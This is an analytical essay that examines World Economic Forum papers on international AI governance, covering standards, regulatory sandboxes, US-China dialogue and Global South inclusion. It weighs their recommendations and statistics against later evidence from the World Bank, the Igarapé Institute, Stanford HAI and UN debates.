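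Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round due in November, and to open a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and China's State Council the "AI Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). An incident channel could be valuable in an emergency, but it would not help the developer who has three tests to run.

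### Compatible technical standards

A technical standard is an agreed document that sets out, for example, how to test a system or what records to keep. The contributors ask national standards bodies to make their work more compatible and to cooperate with international programmes. They name the joint AI committee of ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), and the standards association of IEEE, an engineers' institute. They also want more countries to have the capacity to take part, because governments may ignore standards they did not help write. The paper again contains no deadline, and no target such as a number of standards or participating countries.

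As evidence of goodwill, "Generative AI Governance" reports that the United States, the EU and China have all signalled that they will try to align with international standards. For the US and China, an endnote cites a long-standing American circular on federal agencies' use of standards and a Chinese national plan from 2021. Both predate the boom in generative AI, so they show a general policy on standards, not a response to the problem the paper describes.

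The EU's commitment has more legal weight, because companies can use harmonised standards to show that they comply with the AI Act. This also explains the objection, which the contributors mention citing the European Trade Union Confederation, that governments can use standards to hand regulatory power to private actors. For instance, the Act requires high-risk systems to be adequately accurate. If a standard specifies how to measure accuracy and what level is adequate, its drafters decide much of what that requirement means in practice.

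The contributors reply only that standards are increasingly recognised as important for trade, investment and national values, which does not answer the objection. They propose wider participation to solve a different problem. It would help a little here by bringing in more countries, but elected legislators would still have delegated the decision.

Progress since then has been slow. By July 2026, European standards bodies had approved the first standard from their joint AI committee, CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, and participants in that month's Brookings discussion listed it among the summer's successes. By then the EU was already postponing the Act's high-risk duties, partly because the standards were late. Relying on standards can make laws easier to comply with across borders, but it also allows delays in a technical committee to hold up the law.

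The United States has moved towards arrangements that other countries would find difficult to recognise. "Generative AI Governance" had cited the National Institute of Standards and Technology's (NIST) risk management framework as support for trustworthy AI standards. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order under which developers of the most capable models can voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access before release. Brookings reports that the government will select these models through a classified process, which the Treasury and two security agencies will lead and on which NIST will be consulted. Foreign regulators cannot easily accept the results because they are not allowed to see the process.

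### Regulatory sandboxes

The third recommendation is for flexible mechanisms beyond legislation, with the regulatory sandbox as the main example. It calls for governments to clarify the purpose of their rules and what compliance requires, and for supervisory authorities to give companies enough confidence to take part and help develop good practice. As with the other recommendations, the paper sets no date and no test of whether a sandbox has worked.

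The contributors say that Singapore, the United Arab Emirates, Brazil, the UK, the EU and Mauritius have "pioneered" AI sandboxes, but their endnotes support a weaker claim. For Brazil they cite an October 2023 call for contributions to a planned sandbox, and for the EU a press release about the provisional deal on the AI Act. Singapore had announced its sandbox for evaluating generative AI less than three months before the paper came out. The contributors report no results from any of the six, such as how many companies took part, what the regulators learned or whether they changed a rule afterwards. The paper shows that governments liked the idea, but gives no evidence that sandboxes make AI safer or regulation better.

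It is also unclear how a sandbox in one country would make rules compatible between countries. A regulator that adapts its rules to local experiments might well make them less compatible with its neighbours' rules. It is easier to see how a sandbox could help if several countries run it together, so that a company tests a product once under the supervision of all of them. At the July meeting, Gill suggested this as one possible route to interoperability, with joint pilots and shared evidence.

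It was still only a proposal two months later. In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*, Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's technology minister, and Rebecca Finlay (2026) called for a small group of countries to pilot a handful of cross-border sandboxes and share the results openly. They noted that financial regulators already do something similar through the Global Financial Innovation Network. That precedent is encouraging, though financial regulators have had much longer to develop common methods.

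The contributors acknowledge the danger that companies may capture the regulators they work with. A regulator who spends months with a company's engineers may come to see the product as they do, and firms outside the sandbox have no such access. But the contributors ask authorities to address "the fear of regulatory capture", which better public relations could reduce without preventing capture, and they suggest no safeguard against capture itself.

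### More specific advice in October 2024

Nine months later the same working group, which by then had more than 110 members, produced a longer white paper, the World Economic Forum's *Governance in the Age of Generative AI* (2024). It has three named lead authors, two from Accenture and one from the Forum. Its advice to governments is organised under three "pillars".

Under "Harness past", governments should look for gaps and conflicts in existing law before creating new rules or agencies, clarify who is responsible for what, and check whether regulators have the resources to enforce the law. For example, privacy law may require a bank that uses generative AI to collect as little personal data as possible, while anti-money-laundering rules require thorough checks on its clients. That conflict arises within a single country, so better international coordination alone would not remove it.

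"Build present" sets out what governments should do for each group that the January paper had only invited to take part. They should give small companies training and access to advice, large companies clearer guidance on where rules overlap, academics computing power and data, and civil society groups funding for independent assessments. The authors also propose some safeguards against undue influence, including term limits on advisory boards and disclosure of industry's role in research partnerships, but they don't extend these to sandboxes, where the January paper had raised the problem.

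"Plan future" covers training for officials, monitoring of new capabilities, planning for different scenarios and regulation that adapts to its own effects. It ends with six areas for international cooperation:

- **Standards:** make test certificates interoperable where possible, and use trade agreements to support this.
- **Safety:** coordinate the work of national AI safety institutes.
- **Risks:** agree on how to classify and manage risks, perhaps with an international observatory to identify new ones.
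- **Prohibitions:** negotiate treaties or other norms against specific forms of AI research and use.
- **Knowledge:** share tools and case studies, for instance through a "global governance sandbox".
- **Infrastructure:** explore shared access to, or ownership of, computing power and data.

The first and third items come close to the definition missing from the January paper. Common standards could apply to high-risk uses everywhere, while each jurisdiction would decide which uses are high-risk. In the three-market example, the developer could reuse its test certificate but would still need a lawyer in each market to find out whether the certificate was required there. This saves less than full harmonisation would, but it is easier to negotiate because no government has to give up its own view of acceptable risk.

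The white paper explains what should be done in more detail than who should do it. It welcomes the network of safety institutes agreed at the 2024 Seoul summit, but it does not name an organisation to run the observatory or negotiate the prohibitions, and it sets no deadlines.

At the July 2026 meeting, Costa Rica proposed reaching a "minimal viable interoperability" before the 2027 Dialogue. This would consist of shared terms, comparable risk categories, consistent documentation, compatible incident reports and tests in several languages. Mutual recognition of tests, audits and certificates would come later. The proposal overlaps considerably with the Forum's list, but these ideas were common among people working on AI governance by then, and Costa Rica did not attribute them to the Forum in its presentation.

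## What does it ask for the Global South, and on what evidence?

The last part of the World Economic Forum's paper covers the Global South and distinguishes access to AI from inclusion. Access means being able to use AI, for example to improve health services, schools or harvests. Inclusion means helping to build the technology and make the rules for it.

A hospital in Malawi that uses an American model to translate medical notes has access to AI. Inclusion would mean that Malawian engineers had adapted the model to local languages, or that Malawi's government had helped decide how developers must test it. The contributors worry that access alone would leave developing countries as "mere endpoints" of the industry, which buy the technology or supply digital labour for it. The Igarapé Institute, a Brazilian think tank, gives an example of that labour in *Responsible Artificial Intelligence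 Efforts in the Global South* (2024). Kenyan workers who labelled data to train AI models faced harassment, union-busting and exposure to graphic images and text, and the supposedly global AI policies written in rich countries did not regulate their work.

Later figures suggest that the distinction is useful. According to the World Bank's *Strengthening AI Foundations* (2025), more than 40 per cent of ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025 came from middle-income countries, led by Brazil, India, Indonesia and Viet Nam. But high-income countries accounted for 87 per cent of notable AI models, and China probably built most of the rest. Use has therefore spread much further than development, though it is still uneven, since middle-income countries have roughly three-quarters of the world's population.

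### The four barriers

The contributors list four sources of inequality in a table, shortened here. The last column shows how many references they cite for each.

| Barrier | Problem | What they conclude | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Only a few company laboratories can afford the computing power, cloud services and energy | Most people may have no part in developing advanced models | 4 |
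| Data | The main models learn from North American, European and Chinese data | Developing countries need to be actively included | 0 |
| Talent | Students often lack suitable education and mentoring | Local teaching and expertise would widen where research happens | 0 |
| Governance | Governments lack money and expertise, and regulators are underfunded | Power imbalances may grow, and privacy violations and misuse may follow | 1 |

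None of the four sources the paper cites on infrastructure is mainly about developing countries. The paper supports its claim that only a few laboratories can afford the research with testimony on government procurement that Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, gave to a US Senate committee. The *Government AI Readiness Index 2023* (Hankins, Fuentes Nettel and colleagues, 2023), an Oxford Insights report that the paper cites elsewhere, would have been better evidence. In that index, North America scores 80.57 out of 100 for infrastructure and Sub-Saharan Africa scores 25.98.

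The gap remains large. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts the AI supercomputers that governments own or share with companies. By 2025 there were 85 in China, 44 in Europe and Central Asia and 41 in North America, compared with eight in Latin America and the Caribbean, three in the Middle East and North Africa and two in South Asia. Organisations in poorer regions can also rent privately owned computers through cloud services, so the count understates their access. But renting leaves them dependent on a foreign company's prices and willingness to supply them.

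An example from the Igarapé Institute's *Governance Gaps* (2025) illustrates the data problem. Americans credit the Wright brothers with the first powered flight, while Brazilians celebrate Alberto Santos-Dumont. A model trained mostly on American text will probably give the American answer, even to Brazilian schoolchildren. "Generative AI Governance" proposes "active inclusion" in response, which only restates the goal. It doesn't discuss who would collect data in less common languages, pay for it or own the result.

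Ownership matters because many governments don't want their data to leave the country. Stanford HAI reports that by the end of 2024, Sub-Saharan Africa had adopted 71 data localisation measures, which restrict where organisations may store or process data. Europe and Central Asia had 66 and North America had three. A developer who wants more African data may therefore have to process it in Africa, where computing power is scarce, so the first two barriers can make each other worse.

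The contributors recommend high-quality local education to develop talent. This would help, but they don't mention that skilled people often leave for richer countries with better funding, a problem the Igarapé Institute points out. When these people leave, most of the benefit of their training goes to the countries they move to. Countries also need jobs for the people they train, and there are some signs of these. The World Bank found that vacancies for generative AI work rose ninefold between 2021 and 2024, and that one in five was in a middle-income country.

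The evidence on governance is thin too. The contributors say that regulators in poorer countries are "severely underfunded" but give no budgets or staff numbers. The United Nations Development Programme describes the practical difficulty better in *Seeing Around the Bend*. It reports that in many countries AI enters institutions through software platforms, purchasing decisions and suppliers' tools before anyone has a system to coordinate or evaluate it. A health ministry may start using AI because a supplier updated its office software, without any official deciding to.

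### What would "co-governance" mean?

The contributors argue that the main debates on AI governance leave out the history of power and exploitation between countries. They add that some of the Global South's concerns differ from the risks that dominate those debates, but they don't name these concerns. They conclude that current forms of inclusion are not enough and that the Global South should engage in "co-governance".

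The word "co-governance" appears once, in the last sentence before the paper's conclusion, and the contributors don't define it or specify any seats, votes, funds or institutions. If an international body set safety tests for AI models, co-governance could mean paying for Ghana's delegates to attend, reserving a third of the seats for African countries, or letting those countries block a test that ignores their languages. These would give Ghana very different amounts of power, and a government could endorse co-governance while offering only to pay for travel. The paper's own working group was a poor model, with at most four members from organisations in the Global South.

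Giving governments seats would also not be enough to achieve the multistakeholder process the contributors want. In the Igarapé Institute's 2025 database, governments issued 92 per cent of the AI policy initiatives from the Global South, while non-profit organisations issued 3 per cent and universities 1 per cent. In richer countries, governments issued 63 per cent. If countries in the Global South sent only officials to an international body, the people who label data or live with AI-assisted policing might still have no say.

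It is also unclear which countries the contributors mean by the Global South. Their list of regions leaves out South-East Asia, the Middle East and North Africa, yet they later name Viet Nam and Indonesia alongside Colombia, Brazil, Mauritius, Rwanda and Sierra Leone as countries with significant activity. This matters because the paper's statistics depend on which countries are included.

### Where AI policies come from

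According to the contributors, AI policies come "predominantly" from China, the EU and North America, though these together account for only 46 per cent of the total. Latin America's share is 5.7 per cent and Africa's is 2.4 per cent. The contributors do not explain where the remaining 45.9 per cent comes from. Presumably it includes the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, India, Singapore and Australia, and perhaps international organisations.

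The figures are also hard to check. The endnote cites the OECD's entire online database of AI policies without giving a search query, a list of countries or an access date. The database changes constantly, so a reader who repeats the count today will get different numbers.

The OECD.AI database is also incomplete. *The OECD.AI Policy Navigator* (2025) describes a collection from "more than 80 jurisdictions and organisations", which is well short of every country. *Initiatives by 62 Governments According to the OECD.AI Website*, an earlier tally, removed blank and duplicate entries, and notes that Mauritius, Nigeria, Rwanda and Uganda entered the database only after the tally was finished. Some of Africa's low share may therefore reflect missing records rather than missing policies.

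The Igarapé Institute's two counts give similar shares for both regions. The percentages for Igarapé in this table are calculated from its totals.

| Count | All initiatives | Africa | Latin America and the Caribbean |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Forum's paper | Not stated | 2.4% | 5.7% |
| Igarapé Institute, to December 2023 | 473 | 11 (2.3%) | 26 (5.5%) |
| Igarapé Institute, to the end of 2024 | 734 | 15 (2.0%), Sub-Saharan only | 45 (6.1%) |

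This confirmation is weaker than it looks, because Igarapé took much of its data from the same OECD database. But its researchers also used other collections and searched for policies themselves, and they too found very few from Africa. The contributors were probably right about the pattern, even if their exact percentages are unreliable.

A more hopeful figure in the 2025 count is the Global South's share of initiatives, which rose from 20 per cent in 2017 to 38 per cent in 2024. The 38 per cent must refer to new initiatives in that year, because the Global South accounts for 183 of the 734 initiatives over the whole period, or 25 per cent. Igarapé's definition of the Global South includes all of Asia except Israel, Japan and South Korea, so it counts China and Singapore, which have 51 initiatives between them. Without those two, the share for the whole period falls to 18 per cent. The Forum's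 contributors would exclude both countries, and much of the apparent progress depends on whether they are counted.

All these counts are also weak because they give a binding law the same weight as a page of recommendations, although their effects are hardly comparable. In the 2025 database, laws and binding agreements together make up about 3 per cent of entries. Most countries, rich or poor, had no comprehensive AI law in force by January 2025. Igarapé found only three: the EU's, China's and one in Peru that mainly promotes the use of AI.

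### Countries without a strategy

The contributors' other main statistic is that 114 of 193 countries (59 per cent) had no national AI strategy in 2023, and that these were "almost exclusively from the Global South". They cite Hankins and colleagues, who assessed 193 countries and recorded whether each had a strategy. But neither the findings nor the description of methods in that source includes the number 114, so the contributors presumably calculated it from the underlying scores.

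The total is plausible. Hankins and colleagues report that 78 per cent of countries in South and Central Asia had no strategy, and that only four countries in Sub-Saharan Africa had one by the end of 2023. The claim that the countries without strategies are "almost exclusively" in the Global South is more doubtful. That wording allows for exceptions such as Romania, Croatia and New Zealand, which also lacked strategies. But Bahrain, Iraq and Tunisia had only announced plans, and all three are outside the regions the contributors list as the Global South. The claim fits the usual, broader meaning of "Global South" better than the contributors' definition.

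A country can also have relevant rules without an AI strategy. Nigeria passed a data protection law in 2023 while it was still preparing its AI strategy. That law may do more than a strategy would for a Nigerian whose data a company misuses.

The contributors left out an encouraging finding from the same report, that half of the strategies governments published or announced in 2023 came from low- and lower-middle-income countries. Rwanda became the first low-income country to publish one, with help from the Forum and others.

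The trend has continued. More than half of the strategies adopted in 2024 came from emerging economies, according to Stanford HAI. Its map of strategies now includes Ethiopia, Ghana, Nigeria, Sri Lanka, Nepal, Costa Rica and Jamaica, but it has no total to compare directly with the figure of 114. Intelpoint's *Only 16 African countries have launched national AI strategies* reports that 16 of Africa's 54 countries had done so as of July 2025. That count is approximate, since Intelpoint describes Nigeria both as having launched a strategy and as still drafting one.

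These figures measure governments' intentions. Stanford HAI warns that its data show what governments have published, not how well they have carried it out. A strategy also does little to strengthen a regulator without a budget, and Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) find in the latest Oxford Insights index that many places still lack dedicated funding for AI.

Participation in international rule-making is similarly uneven. The Igarapé Institute cites a 2025 UN report that found 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, had not proposed any international AI policy instrument and were not bound by one. That figure predates the UN's Global Dialogue and the World AI Cooperation Organization, both of which have brought in many developing countries. Far fewer countries are now absent from every international discussion of AI, but attending discussions still falls far short of co-governance.

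### The press release's larger demands

In the press release that the World Economic Forum published with the paper, the Alliance made more practical requests. It called for wider access to computing power, better data in more countries, and foundation models (large general-purpose models that other developers can build on) adapted to local needs. It also called for new institutional frameworks and partnerships between governments and companies to support this work. In the paper, the contributors describe the shortage of computing power but do not ask anyone to supply more.

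The request to adapt models has held up well. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) argues that developing countries should adapt AI to their own languages, data and institutions rather than just import it, and that they do not need to build enormous general-purpose models. It recommends "small AI", meaning cheap tools that work through text messages, voice calls or basic phones. Such tools could, for example, give farmers more accurate weather forecasts.

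If the World Bank is right that a country can benefit from AI without the computing power to train an advanced model, the infrastructure barrier is lower than the Forum's table suggests. The country would still depend on whoever built the underlying model. The Bank therefore advises governments to make sure their systems work with several suppliers, which gives them some bargaining power but no say in how those suppliers design their models.

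Like the paper, the press release contains no amounts of money or computing time, and it does not say who would provide them.

### What followed

The press release included one specific plan. Paula Ingabire, Rwanda's technology minister, announced that Rwanda and the Forum would hold a summit on AI in Africa towards the end of 2024 to help African countries agree on common risks and opportunities, and eventually on a unified strategy. The summit took place in Kigali in April 2025, a few months late, and thousands of delegates attended, according to Stanford HAI. They discussed how AI could help development and how it might affect jobs. In May the African Union declared AI a strategic priority and stressed inclusion and funding for start-ups, though such a declaration sets a direction for governments and does not itself provide the funding.

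The Forum's next publication on the subject, "Blueprint for Intelligent Economies" (January 2025), offers only advice, as the 2024 paper does.

In February 2026 India hosted the international AI summit in New Delhi, the first in the series begun at Bletchley Park to be held in a developing country. Before the summit, Iida and colleagues thought other countries might adopt parts of the IndiaAI Mission, the government's programme to build a large domestic AI industry. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, lists India among the few places with working public programmes in all three of computing power, models and data. Many other countries have single projects, some of which are not yet running.

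The same gap between announcement and delivery makes progress in Africa hard to judge. In March 2025 Cassava Technologies, founded by the Zimbabwean businessman Strive Masiyiwa, announced a partnership with the chipmaker Nvidia to build the continent's first "AI factory", a data centre for AI. This plan is more concrete than a summit declaration, but African universities won't benefit until the data centre is running and they can afford to use it.

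Developing countries were still asking for a larger role in AI governance at the United Nations in September 2026, according to a Reuters report carried by Dunya News, *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026). Jahangir and Hendrix (2026) collected speeches from that month's General Assembly in *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*. Türkiye's president called for a UN convention on AI, and South Korea's president proposed a "Global AI Hub" so that no country would miss out on the technology's basic benefits. Both proposals are more specific than "co-governance", but neither the convention nor the hub exists yet.

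Pakistan raised a problem that the Forum's contributors had not discussed. It supported calls to slow development of the most advanced AI, but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". If the leading countries agree to limit powerful models, they may also restrict who can obtain them, and countries without such models would lose the most. Pakistan could accept a slower pace and still object to being excluded from setting it.
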